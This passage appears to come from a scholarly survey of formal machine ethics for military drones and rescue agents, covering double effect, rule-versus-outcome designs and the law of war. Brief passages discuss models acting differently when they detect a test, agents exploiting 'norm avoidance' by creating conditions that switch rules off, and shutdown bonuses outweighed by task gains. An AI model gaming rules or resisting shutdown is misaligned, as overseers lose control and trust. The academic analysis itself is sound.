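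Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way around it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

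The same reasoning distinguishes the two raids. If the residents were certain to die without any bombing, and their deaths would cause the same panic, the second planner would have no reason to attack, but the first would still want to destroy the factory. Testers could make this kind of change in a simulation and see whether the machine changes its plan, without examining the machine's internal workings. Ward and colleagues apply their definition to reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and to language models. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts a related definition to situations with several agents.

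We can infer an agent's intention from its behaviour only under certain assumptions. Ward and colleagues assume that the agent chooses optimally as circumstances change, and that it alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would not meet these assumptions. Chupilkin's experiment found large changes in models' willingness to start a war when the prompt merely mentioned a test.

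*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses an "intention quotient", which measures how close an agent comes to making an outcome as likely as it could, on a scale from 0 for the lowest probability it could have produced to 1 for the highest. If its choices could make a death anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely and it makes the death 70 per cent likely, the quotient is 0.75. The quotient cannot distinguish aims from side effects in a single decision. If the only options are to bomb the factory or do nothing, bombing gives the highest available probability of both destroying the factory and killing the neighbours, so the quotient is 1 for each.

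### Redescribing the harm

An attacker can often describe a harm so narrowly that it no longer seems part of the plan. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In a well-known version, the pilot who bombs homes insists that he only needs the residents to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, and that he would be delighted if they later turned out to be alive. Few people would accept this excuse, but it is hard to state a principle that rules it out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no clear solution has emerged.

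Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's means test handles the excuse well. A plan that includes only "residents seem dead" may pass the clause on bad intentions, but the means test removes the residents themselves. Without them, nobody can seem dead and the surrender doesn't follow. The philosopher Warren Quinn made a similar proposal. He thought the doctrine should cover harm that comes from deliberately involving people in something to further one's own purpose, even if the harm itself isn't useful.

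But deleting people can remove too much. Suppose a drone has located a hidden depot only because a civilian driver stopped there, and the driver will die in the strike. If the model stores the location as "where the driver stopped", deleting the driver also deletes the location. The program then wrongly classifies his death as a means of destroying the depot.

The wording of a harm can have the same effect. If the model records the harm as "watchman dead", the program deletes only the watchman, and the bombs still destroy the factory. If it records the harm as "watchman dead in factory", the program deletes the factory too, and the raid fails. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the test a "first cut" and admit that it becomes less intuitive when the harm and the good effect involve the same object.

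Ward and colleagues' definition depends on a causal diagram. If the diagram shows the residents' deaths causing them to seem dead, the deaths count as intended. If a programmer instead draws the deaths and the appearance of death as two separate effects of the explosion, guaranteeing the deaths alone would not break morale, so the deaths count as a side effect. The problem of closeness therefore reappears, because the programmer's choice of diagram determines whether the deaths count as intended.

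People's labels of harms as intended or unintended would not be neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If someone diverts a trolley and kills a worker, people may say he intended the death if he did it to save a rare wildflower, but not if he did it to save five people. A program trained on such labels would learn moral disapproval as if it were a fact about intention.

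### Later versions

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a version of double effect that allows self-sacrifice. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body as a means of protecting others, which the 2017 version would forbid. The new version permits harm as a means if the agent knows the harm affects only itself. A robot could therefore use its own body to shield people from a grenade, but could not push a soldier onto it.

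This version also bases the prohibition check and the net utility on what the agent believes at the time. This suits a legal rule about expected harm, but the clauses do not require those beliefs to be reasonable. A machine could therefore pass the test if a careless search led it to believe, wrongly, that the homes were empty. Govindarajulu and colleagues have released their theorem prover as open-source software. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) restates the doctrine for simulations in which an AI system intervenes in a shooting.

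A more recent approach trains a language model on written principles. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small model on answers revised to fit one of four written constitutions. The deontological constitution draws on Kant's ethics and forbids using people merely as tools for someone else's goals, an idea close to the condition on means. Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. On a questionnaire, the copies endorsed the moral outlook of their constitutions, even when the safety examples covered only one subject, such as harassment. But the questionnaire used general statements, such as ones about following moral rules whatever the consequences, and agreeing with these is much easier than working out whether a particular death is a means or a side effect.

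### Whether intention matters to permissibility

T. M. Scanlon denies that a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks intention matters instead when we assess how someone deliberated. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar objection by imagining a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains an arms factory and a children's hospital. She argued that it would be odd to reply that this depends on what he will intend when he drops the bombs.

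Suppose two drones propose identical strikes on the factory, each expected to kill ten residents, but one drone has learned to value civilian deaths for their own sake. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's clauses block that drone's strike and permit the other. If Scanlon is right, both strikes are equally permissible, and blocking one leaves the factory working because of a difference that affects no one on the ground.

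Defenders of double effect can reply that intentions affect what an agent does when circumstances change. If the residents left before the strike, one drone would still bomb the factory, while the other might follow them. Quinn's account suggests a different reply, that using people for one's own purposes wrongs them in a way that harming them incidentally does not. This helps explain why bombing homes to cause panic is worse than bombing the factory, but not why the two factory strikes should differ, since destroying the factory doesn't require the residents in either case.

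The reply about changing circumstances seems stronger for machines, because one program may make thousands of decisions. But it mainly supports testing a machine's intentions before deployment. A drone that values civilian deaths should not fly at all, and blocking one of its strikes would leave it dangerous.

Trumbull (2023) objects that double effect permits too much. He argues that people lose their right to life only by doing something morally relevant, so the doctrine cannot justify foreseeable harm to innocent civilians, whatever the attacker intends. He would not discard the legal principle of proportionality entirely, but he considers it morally flawed because it allows harm to innocent and non-innocent civilians alike. On his view, the factory raid could satisfy every clause of the doctrine and still wrong the residents. Delegates drafting Additional Protocol I raised a practical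 objection to a total ban on incidental harm, and that objection also applies to his view.

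## Formal ways to rank rules above outcomes

A double-effect test approves or rejects one act at a time. A machine that has several options also needs a way to rank them, and its designer has to decide how breaking a rule affects an option's place in the ranking. There are at least five designs:

1. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from an option's utility for each rule it breaks. The machine picks the highest total.
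2. A filter removes every option that breaks a rule. The machine picks the remaining option with the highest utility.
3. Lexical priority ranks options by how far they break the rules and uses utility only to separate ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match.
4. Constrained maximisation looks for the way of behaving that has the highest expected utility while keeping expected violations under a limit.
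5. Argumentation lets each moral theory raise objections to the options. The machine picks the option that survives them best.

Arkin's governor is a filter, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) observes that most machines combining deontology and consequentialism give deontology a similarly narrow role, often as constraints fixed in advance within a broader consequentialist framework.

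### Four options and a hospital

Suppose a machine has the four options below, with invented figures. Utility is military advantage minus twice the expected civilian casualties, and a proportionality cap limits those casualties to a fifth of the advantage. Option C would destroy an empty but protected hospital.

| Option | Advantage | Casualties | Utility | Within the cap? | Strikes a hospital? |
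|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 10 | No | No |
| B | 9 | 1 | 7 | Yes | No |
| C | 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| D (hold fire) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

A machine that only maximises utility picks C. With a penalty of 50 for striking a hospital, C's utility falls to −10 and the machine picks A. A filter that enforces both the hospital ban and the cap removes C and A, so the machine picks B.

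The difference between A and B comes from the cap, not from the choice between a penalty and a filter. If the designer also subtracted 50 for breaking the cap, A would fall to −40 and the penalty design would pick B too. The two designs choose differently if someone revalues the advantage of C at 100. C then scores 50 after the penalty, so the penalty design strikes the hospital, while the filter still picks B. Raising the penalty to 100 would prevent the strike, but only until someone valued the target at 150.

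Lexical priority gives the same answers as the filter here. If the hospital ban is the only rule, A, B and D tie with no violations, and A wins on utility. If breaking the cap also counts as a violation, only B and D tie, and B wins.

The filter and lexical priority differ when every option breaks a rule. Suppose an aircraft has lost power and can only steer its fall, either onto a church that stands alone or onto a church and a clinic that stand together. The filter removes both options and leaves the machine no choice, so the designer has to add a fallback. Lexical priority picks the church that stands alone, because that breaks fewer rules. The difference seldom matters for a decision to attack, since holding fire is nearly always available and breaks no prohibition.

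Filters can also reduce computation. A plan with 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion versions, and a prohibition that settles ten of those decisions leaves about a million to evaluate. Stenseke lists shorter running time among the main uses of rules in these hybrids, but warns that a machine following a quick rule may miss a better outcome that a longer search would have found.

None of the first three designs stops a machine from exploiting the wording of a rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, calls this "norm avoidance". In some of the cases Alcaraz tests, the agent itself creates the condition that switches a norm off. A hospital loses its protection if the people misusing it ignore a warning, so a machine that gained by attacking could learn to send warnings that nobody could answer.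 The attack would then break no rule as written, so even strict lexical priority would allow it.

### How large a penalty has to be

If every utility lies between a minimum *m* and a maximum *M*, any penalty greater than *M* − *m* ranks every option that breaks a rule below every option that does not. A penalty of 50 was large enough for the original utilities, which ran from 0 to 40, but too small after the revaluation, when they ran from 0 to 100. Without a limit on utility, a large enough gain can therefore outweigh any finite penalty.

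Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, found the same problem in machines that must shut down when told to. In their model, a machine earns a bonus for obeying, and the bonus has to exceed anything it could gain by disobeying. No fixed bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, because the gains add up. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 is enough when one task is at stake, but not when three are, because together they may be worth 30.

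Benavoli and colleagues score each plan with a pair of numbers, the first for obedience and the second for the task. They compare the pairs lexically, so the task score matters only when obedience is equal. The pair (1, 8) ranks above (1, 3), and both rank above (0, 1,000). Benavoli and colleagues use pairs instead of an infinite bonus for obedience because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the machine couldn't distinguish a good obedient plan from a poor one.

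A designer can instead keep a single number by compressing the utilities. Replacing each utility *u* with *u*/(1 + |*u*|) preserves the order of the options and keeps the values between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 2 outweighs any difference between them. A then scores 0.909 and B scores 0.875, while C scores −1.010 even when its advantage is 100.

This works when the results are certain, but compression distorts choices that involve risk. An even chance of a utility of 40 or 0 has an average utility of 20, but its average compressed value is only 0.488. The machine would instead choose a certain utility of 7, which has a compressed value of 0.875.

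Compression also weakens the prohibition when a violation is only possible. If the building in option C has a 3 per cent chance of being a hospital, C scores about 0.976 − 0.06, or 0.916, which beats A. C stops beating A only when that chance reaches about 3.3 per cent. The designer has set this risk limit unintentionally, and it changes whenever the value of the target or of the alternatives changes.

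Lexical priority has the opposite problem, because the smallest difference in the risk of breaking the top rule settles the choice. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine with "do not kill" as its top priority might refuse to drive out for coffee. They think the shutdown instruction is easier to rank first, because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. The rules of attack lack that certainty, so a designer who ranked them first would have to treat small risks of a violation as zero, which brings back the problems with risk thresholds.

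### Debreu's result

Compressing utility works because the first criterion, whether the hospital ban is broken, has only two values. It fails if the first criterion can vary continuously, as a probability can. In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexical order over two continuous quantities.

To see why, suppose some function *v* did represent such an order. Let *r* be the probability that an option breaks no rule and *u* its utility, where each can be any number from 0 to 1. The machine compares options by *r* first and then by *u*.

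For every value of *r*, the option (*r*, 1) is better than (*r*, 0), so *v*(*r*, 1) is greater than *v*(*r*, 0), and the gap between these two numbers contains at least one fraction. If *s* is greater than *r*, even the worst option at *s* is better than the best option at *r*, so the gap for *s* lies entirely above the gap for *r*. The gaps therefore never overlap, and each must contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, because all the fractions fit in a numbered list and the real numbers do not. There are not enough fractions for all the gaps, so *v* cannot exist.

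A machine can follow a lexical order despite the theorem, since software can compare the pairs. The theorem matters when a designer wants to use a method that accepts only one number, such as standard reinforcement learning, which trains a machine to maximise a single reward.

A weighted sum can approximate a strict ranking if the designer ignores differences below a certain size. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) score a machine's compliance with each moral norm from 0 to 1 and add the scores using very unequal weights. With two norms and a smallest relevant difference of 0.01, the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1. An improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm then adds 2 to the total, more than the lower norm could ever add. An improvement of 0.004 adds only 0.8, so the lower norm can outweigh it. The weights also grow quickly with the number of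 norms. By the same formula, the top norm has a weight of 20,200 with three norms and 2,040,200 with four.

### Rewriting duties as outcomes

Some philosophers think that following rules and maximising value differ mostly in notation. To "consequentialise" a theory is to rank outcomes so that always choosing the best one gives the same verdicts as the theory. Consequentialisers do this by counting the act as part of its outcome. If one result of option C is that the machine has struck a hospital, and the ranking puts every such outcome last, a pure maximiser will not strike hospitals. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended versions of this project.

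Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that consequentializing, or restating a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes, has limits. He broke consequentialism down into three conditions and described moral theories that violate each of them. One condition is agent neutrality, which requires the same ranking of outcomes for everyone. A side constraint against killing, of the kind Nozick defended, conflicts with it. Suppose Ann and Ben each have to choose between an outcome in which Ann kills a stranger and one in which Ben does. The constraint requires Ann to choose the second and Ben to choose the first, and no single ranking gives both verdicts. Dreier and Portmore allow each agent a separate ranking, which makes both verdicts possible. Whether the result is still consequentialism depends partly on how the word is defined.

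Brown's definition also rules out moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Under some theories, both ways of steering the falling aircraft might be wrong, but a machine that maximises over a finite list always ranks at least one option best.

No fixed ranking of options can capture the rules of attack, because whether a strike is lawful can depend on which other options are available. Suppose a planner can either hold fire or carry out a strike that will probably kill two civilians, which would not be excessive. Both options are lawful, so they must rank equally. If the planner can also carry out an equally effective strike that will probably kill nobody, the duty of precautions forbids the deadlier strike. Holding fire remains lawful, so it must now rank above the deadlier strike.

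A consequentialiser can reply that killing two people when nobody needed to die is a different outcome from killing two people when there was no safer way. This distinction fixes the ranking, but whoever writes the ranking must already know what the law permits for every possible set of options. So the method doesn't help a programmer find the rules, though it may interest a philosopher who wants to know what the two traditions have in common.

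In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) encountered the same circularity in engineering. In the logic they use, an agent's duties are whatever would be true if it acted optimally by some measure of value, so each duty implies a hidden second reward alongside the reward for the agent's task. They never write this second reward down. Doing so would require a criterion for which courses of events deserve the most value, and that criterion would itself be a logical statement of the duty. They also cite proofs that some requirements written in a standard logic of time cannot be captured by any reward added up step by step.

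### Limits on expected violations

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for each step. A policy, written *π*, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, *J*_R(*π*).

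A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step, such as 1 for breaking a rule and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy is

*J*_C(*π*) = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *C*ₜ]

where *C*ₜ is the cost at step *t* and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The machine maximises *J*_R(*π*) over the policies for which *J*_C(*π*) is no greater than a limit *d*. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own limit.

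This design works like a filter on policies if *d* is zero, but if *d* is positive, the machine may choose to break a rule. Suppose the cap has already removed option A, option C (striking the hospital) has a cost of 1, and *d* is 0.1. Always choosing B gives a utility of 7. Choosing B nine times in ten and C once in ten gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 40, or 10.3, with an expected cost of 0.1. The second policy has the higher expected utility and stays within the limit, so the machine will choose to bomb the hospital in a tenth of such cases.

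This is very different from accepting a small risk of mistaking a hospital for a barracks, but the formula treats the two alike. A positive limit may suit quantities such as wear on a motor, where the total matters. A ban on attacking protected people or buildings would need a separate rule against known violations. The discount factor *γ* causes a smaller problem. If it is 0.99, a violation at the hundredth step counts for about 37 per cent as much as one at the start, so the machine can reduce its recorded total by postponing the violation.

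### Letting theories attack each other's options

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) implements a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised for choices under uncertainty. The machine considers each way an action could turn out and checks whether the choice would still be defensible in hindsight. For example, someone who turns down an apple for an even chance of a holiday in Hawaii can defend the gamble even after losing, because the chance was worth taking. Someone who took the apple would find it harder to justify passing up that chance.

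For every possible result of an action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for a different action can attack it only if the result broke a principle that the other action's result did not, and the first action was more likely beforehand than the other to break that principle. For utilitarianism, the conditions compare the utility of the two results and the expected utility of the two actions. The program chooses an action if none of its results is attacked. If there is no such action, it adds up the probabilities of each action's unattacked results and chooses the action with the highest total.

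The test case was a university library system that could recommend a useful book to a student on the night before an exam, but only by drawing on other students' borrowing records. Recommending the book raised the student's chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent. When passing was the only value, the system recommended it. Kolker and colleagues then added a ban on misusing personal data. Every result of recommending the book came under attack, so that action scored 0. The system instead stayed silent, which scored 0.3 because the only result under attack was the student failing, which had a probability of 0.7.

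The rule prevailed here, but the procedure does not guarantee that a rule will outrank outcomes. In the hospital example, each option has one certain result. If the hospital ban is the only rule, option C, striking the hospital, attacks the other three options on grounds of utility, and they attack C for breaking the ban. Kolker and colleagues count attacks in both directions in the library case. Applied to the hospital example, that method leaves all four options under attack, and striking the hospital ties with holding fire. Their printed algorithm instead cancels opposing attacks between the same two arguments, which leaves A and C tied for first.

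The paper allows a designer to give one theory precedence, but that amounts to lexical priority between theories. The method's main attraction is that the attacks can serve as an explanation, since a person can read which objection defeated which option. The method also lets designers mark some goods as immeasurably more important than others. Kolker and colleagues concede that these goods then take priority however unlikely they are, so a tiny chance of the holiday would outrank a free apple every day.

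### Five simulated rescuers

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares several ways of combining rules and outcomes in a simulated rescue. A vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells, which represent dangers such as fire and flooding. A user assigns the vehicle one victim. The vehicle must pick up each victim within 45 units of time, can carry two at once, and must deliver them to a safe haven in the corner. It can enter hazard cells, but doing so breaks a rule.

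The five agents share the same planning software and differ only in when they depart from the plan. Utility in a given state is

*U* = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

- The amoral agent goes straight for the assigned victim and ignores both the hazards and the other victims.
- The utilitarian agent also looks for victims within five cells and makes a detour if picking one up would raise *U*.
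- The deontic agent pursues only the assigned victim. Before each move, it checks whether another move would avoid a hazard, and if so it makes that move instead.
- The combined agent makes detours that raise *U*, but only for victims outside the hazard zones, and it avoids hazards on the way.
- The dutiful agent follows the same rules as the combined agent, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It may make one detour per mission.

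In the utilitarian agent, for example, the penalty is too small. Picking up a victim five moves away adds 50 to *U* for carrying someone and subtracts 5 for time. If four of the five moves enter hazard cells, each of which takes six units of time and adds one unit of exposure, the total subtracted is 29, and the detour still raises *U* by 21.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps under two conditions. In the first, entering a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one. The deontic agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.3 per cent of missions and the dutiful agent in 81.2 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the amoral agent. The utilitarian agent had the lowest rescue rate and broke the hazard rule most often, while the deontic, combined and dutiful agents never broke it. Obeying the rule helped agents rescue victims in this condition because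 entering hazards took extra time.

The second condition removed the extra time but kept the rule:

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued, hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Combined | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |

Under the rule, the deontic agent now failed to rescue its assigned victim in 18.9 per cent of missions, while the amoral agent never failed. Most of these failures probably involved victims inside the hazard zones. Five zones placed at random cover about 18 per cent of the grid on average, allowing for overlaps. If victims can be anywhere on the grid, an agent that never enters a hazard zone would comply perfectly with the rule but leave about that share of them in the fire.

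The dutiful agent did much better than the combined agent at its assigned task and rescued more people in total, averaging 1.54 victims per mission compared with the combined agent's 1.36. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a separate part of moral decision-making that combining utility with prohibitions does not provide.

The experiment supports them on the assigned task, but it is weaker evidence about utilitarianism. The agents compare *U* now with *U* just after the pickup, so they do not account for the chance that the assigned victim may die later because of the detour. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would subtract 100 for that death. The dutiful agent has some of this foresight because it checks the deadline, and it saves more people, so it does better even by the utilitarian measure. A fairer test would give every agent the same ability to predict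 the results of a detour.

### Machines that learn under rules

The rescue agents followed rules that programmers had written. Rosen and colleagues tested whether machines can learn to rank norms, using 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. They trained one learner on the task reward alone and another on the reward minus a penalty for breaking norms. Two more learners used constrained maximisation, and a fifth agent acted at random.

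The learner with the penalty had the best score in all 14 tabulated comparisons. In the standard version with a lever, it scored 0.935, the two constrained learners scored 0.890 and 0.024, and random behaviour scored 0.297. The weaker constrained learner did worse than random behaviour in 13 of the 14.

These results are only weak support for penalties in general, because utility in these worlds has narrow limits. By default, the machine earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step, and nobody can raise the goal's value to 1,000 halfway through, so a large enough penalty is easy to find. The results do show that a sound formal definition of a constraint does not ensure that a learning method will find a good policy under it.

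The total score can also hide how well a machine follows lower-ranked norms. In one world, five people die if the machine does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. If the norm against pushing ranks first and the norm against deaths second, doing nothing scores 0.995, pulling the lever 0.997 and pushing 0.004. Letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002. A machine could therefore score almost perfectly while ignoring the second norm completely, so the separate scores for each norm, which Rosen and colleagues also report, are more informative than the total.

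Makarova and Abbas express the constraint as a logical statement instead of a sum of costs. For example, the machine must have at least an 85 per cent probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. Their method starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint. It then changes the action in one state at a time, keeping a change only if the constraint still holds and utility rises. They prove that this ends in a policy that no single permitted change can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

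In a navigation problem with only six states, the method stopped at an inferior policy. Adding random exploration helped, but even at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. This failure is less serious than breaking the constraint, because the machine still obeys its rule but does its task less well. Makarova and Abbas knew which policy was best only because the problem was small enough for them to check every possible one, which nobody could do for a realistic mission.

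### Whether morality is a constraint on reward

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question the common practice of giving a machine a non-moral reward and constraining it with ethics. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. On their view, morality and self-interest are separate standards, and the same act can be right by one and wrong by the other. A learning machine's ordinary reward works like its self-interest, so calling its behaviour moral requires a separate measure of what is morally better or worse.

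Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of a system that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Its designers trained one policy on the ordinary game, which gave 200 points for eating a frightened ghost, and a second on demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts. A third component switched between the two. But the rewards behind the second policy also covered ordinary aims such as eating dots, so it mixed scoring points with avoiding harm. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral.

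The objection is strong against designs that learn a mixture, and weaker against a filter whose prohibitions an inspector can read. It does apply to the utility in the hospital example, which subtracts civilian casualties from military advantage. A utility of 10 could mean an advantage of 10 with no casualties or 30 with ten casualties, and only the first is within the cap. The cap avoids this confusion by keeping advantage and harm separate until the proportionality test.

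Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a system that gives each value its own reward and ranks the values lexically, but they object to its fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. A fixed order matches the intent of the law for the ban on attacking civilians, but it is harder to defend between two protections, such as those for a church and a clinic. If a designer ranked all churches above all clinics, the falling aircraft would hit a clinic full of patients to spare an empty church.

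## When rules and outcomes conflict, and which should yield

A system that uses rules as a filter rejects any option that breaks one, however good the outcome, while a system that penalizes violations lets a good enough outcome outweigh them. Choosing between these designs is a moral question, and the answer depends partly on the kind of conflict the machine faces. Designers need to distinguish at least four kinds, because a design that handles one well can fail badly in another.

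### Four conflicts

The following cases are invented, with figures chosen to leave little doubt about the facts.

In the fortress case, a garrison is holding out behind walls that no weapon can breach, and storming the fortress would kill about 1,000 soldiers, half from each side. The garrison's families live in a nearby village. If a drone attack there killed about ten family members, the garrison would surrender. The ban on attacking civilians blocks the option with the fewest deaths.

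In the market case, a commander has ordered a drone to attack every enemy supply truck it finds. One truck, carrying blankets, has stopped in a crowded market, where an attack would probably kill 60 civilians. The law resolves this apparent clash of duties, because 60 deaths would be excessive for destroying a load of blankets, and an order cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Arkin and colleagues note that soldiers are bound to obey only lawful orders, and they think an armed robot has the same responsibility to refuse unlawful ones. None of the moral theories below supports this attack either.

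In the prisoner case, a machine schedules transfers out of a prison camp after a war has ended. Article 118 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the state holding prisoners of war to release and repatriate them without delay. But some of these prisoners would probably face torture at home, and other law forbids returning anyone to torture. The machine breaks one rule if it sends them home and the other if it does nothing. The same problem arises in combat when an aircraft has lost power and must fall on one protected building or another.

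In the rooftop case, a drone is guarding a village under attack. A man on a roof is firing a machine gun towards the road, where people are fleeing. The drone's software estimates a 90 per cent probability that he is one of the attackers and a 10 per cent probability that he is a villager shooting back at them. If he is an attacker and nobody stops him, he will kill about ten people. The drone requires 95 per cent certainty before firing, so it does not shoot.

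Holding fire leads to deaths in both cases. At the fortress, those who die are soldiers, and the only way to save them is an attack that the law forbids outright. On the rooftop, the victims are civilians, and shooting the man would be lawful if he is what he appears to be.

### The assumption that doing nothing is safe

When the governor rejects an attack, it substitutes a null response, and the robot flies on without firing. Every prohibition in the prototype concerns the use of lethal force, so the null response can never violate one. The governor defaults to this response if orders are missing, certainty is low, or it can't find an acceptable weapon. Arkin and colleagues present this as a merit, writing that without a human override the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

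The design assumes that inaction breaks no rule and that it does no serious harm. The first assumption holds at the fortress and in the market, because the rules of attack never require anyone to attack, but it fails in the prisoner case, where the law requires action. The second fails on the rooftop, where holding fire leads to nine expected civilian deaths (90 per cent of ten) and shooting leads to 0.1.

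The certainty threshold contains the same assumption in numerical form. A threshold of 95 per cent implies that letting a combatant go is one-nineteenth as bad as killing a civilian by mistake. On the rooftop, letting an attacker go leads to ten civilian deaths, so it is ten times as bad, and shooting has the lower expected harm whenever the probability that the person is an attacker is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This does not by itself justify shooting anybody who has a one in ten chance of being an attacker, because the ten deaths are a prediction and Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I protects a person whose status is in doubt. But the fixed threshold underestimates the harm of inaction here by a factor of 190.

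The simulated rescue vehicles instead default to following their user's orders. The deontic agent built by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues replaces a planned move only if an available alternative is better under the rules. If every move leads into a hazard, no alternative is better, so the vehicle continues with the order, whereas Arkin's robot would stop. Neither design compares the bad options with one another.

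A designer could instead treat holding fire as an option with its own list of broken duties and its own estimate of deaths. That would handle the prisoner and rooftop cases better, but a commander who wants an attack could exaggerate the estimated deaths from holding fire, since nobody can observe the deaths that an attack prevented.

### What the law allows

Military necessity is the plea that an armed force had to break a rule to achieve a vital military aim. Under the law of war, this plea is valid only where the rule itself allows it. For instance, the 1954 Hague Convention lets a state waive its duty to respect cultural property when military necessity "imperatively requires" a waiver, but the ban on attacking civilians has no such clause.

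Hayashi (2025), in *The pseudo-kindness of wartime lawbreakers*, explains that when states adopt a rule without a qualifying clause, they balance the competing interests in advance and take that task away from the commander. His example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles because they caused needless suffering. A commander who fired them could not plead that the suffering had been useful in his particular battle. The United Nations' International Law Commission took a similar position. Under its 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot use the general plea of necessity if the obligation it broke excludes that plea, and the Commission named humanitarian conventions on armed conflict as obligations of this kind.

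Attacking the village beside the fortress is therefore unlawful whether it would save 1,000 soldiers or 100,000. The International Court of Justice came closest to leaving room for an exception in 1996, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. Even then, it did not permit attacks on civilians.

In 2010 Gabriella Blum, a law professor, proposed changing the law to add a defence of "humanitarian necessity" for people who break a rule to reduce suffering. As Hayashi sets it out, the accused must have aimed to minimise harm to people other than their own compatriots, must reasonably have expected the act to achieve this directly, and must have had no less harmful alternative. The reduction in harm must also be significant. At the fortress, the lives of the 500 enemy soldiers would be weighed against those of ten villagers, but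 the 500 soldiers on the drone's own side would not count. The plea might still fail because the lives are saved only through a military victory. Blum generally treats that as too indirect, though she suggests that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have been an exception.

Hayashi objects that a law can aim to reduce suffering without allowing each soldier to do whatever seems likely to reduce it. He also disputes the prediction that cruelty shortens wars. Helmuth von Moltke, who directed the Prussian campaign against France in 1870, called a speedy end the "greatest kindness" in war. His army burned villages in reprisal for ambushes and besieged Paris. But the French formed a new government after their emperor's capture and fought on for months. Paris surrendered because of a failed breakout, a botched uprising and approaching hunger, not because of the bombardment in January 1871.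 One war, chosen by a critic, is limited evidence, but it shows how much the fortress case assumes, since killing a garrison's families could just as easily make the soldiers fight to the last man.

The prisoner case is legally less settled. Hayashi hypothesizes that a humanitarian imperative may sometimes oblige a state to depart from an unqualified rule. One of his two main examples is prisoners at risk. The other is prisoners whom a state holds aboard ships because it has no suitable site nearby, although the Third Convention requires it to hold them on land. He limits the idea to clashes between duties that are not evil in themselves, so it could never justify killing civilians.

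### Limits on what one may do to a person

Moral theories may differ from the law on what is permitted. The strictest theory considered here is absolutism, which Nagel (1972) defended in *War and Massacre* against the reasoning he saw behind American conduct in Vietnam. His absolute prohibitions include one on deliberately killing civilians, prisoners and medical staff. An absolutist still tries to achieve the best results she can without violating these prohibitions. They work like Nozick's side constraints, so she may not commit one murder to prevent several.

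Nagel bases the prohibition on the relation between attacker and victim. Hostile treatment of a person, he argues, has to respond to something about that person. Firing at a man who is throwing grenades at you meets this condition, but shooting his wife and children to distract him does not, even if it works. Nagel connects this with what one could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell someone left on a sinking ship that she had to save the others, but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that it was necessary to burn them to give their government a reason to surrender.

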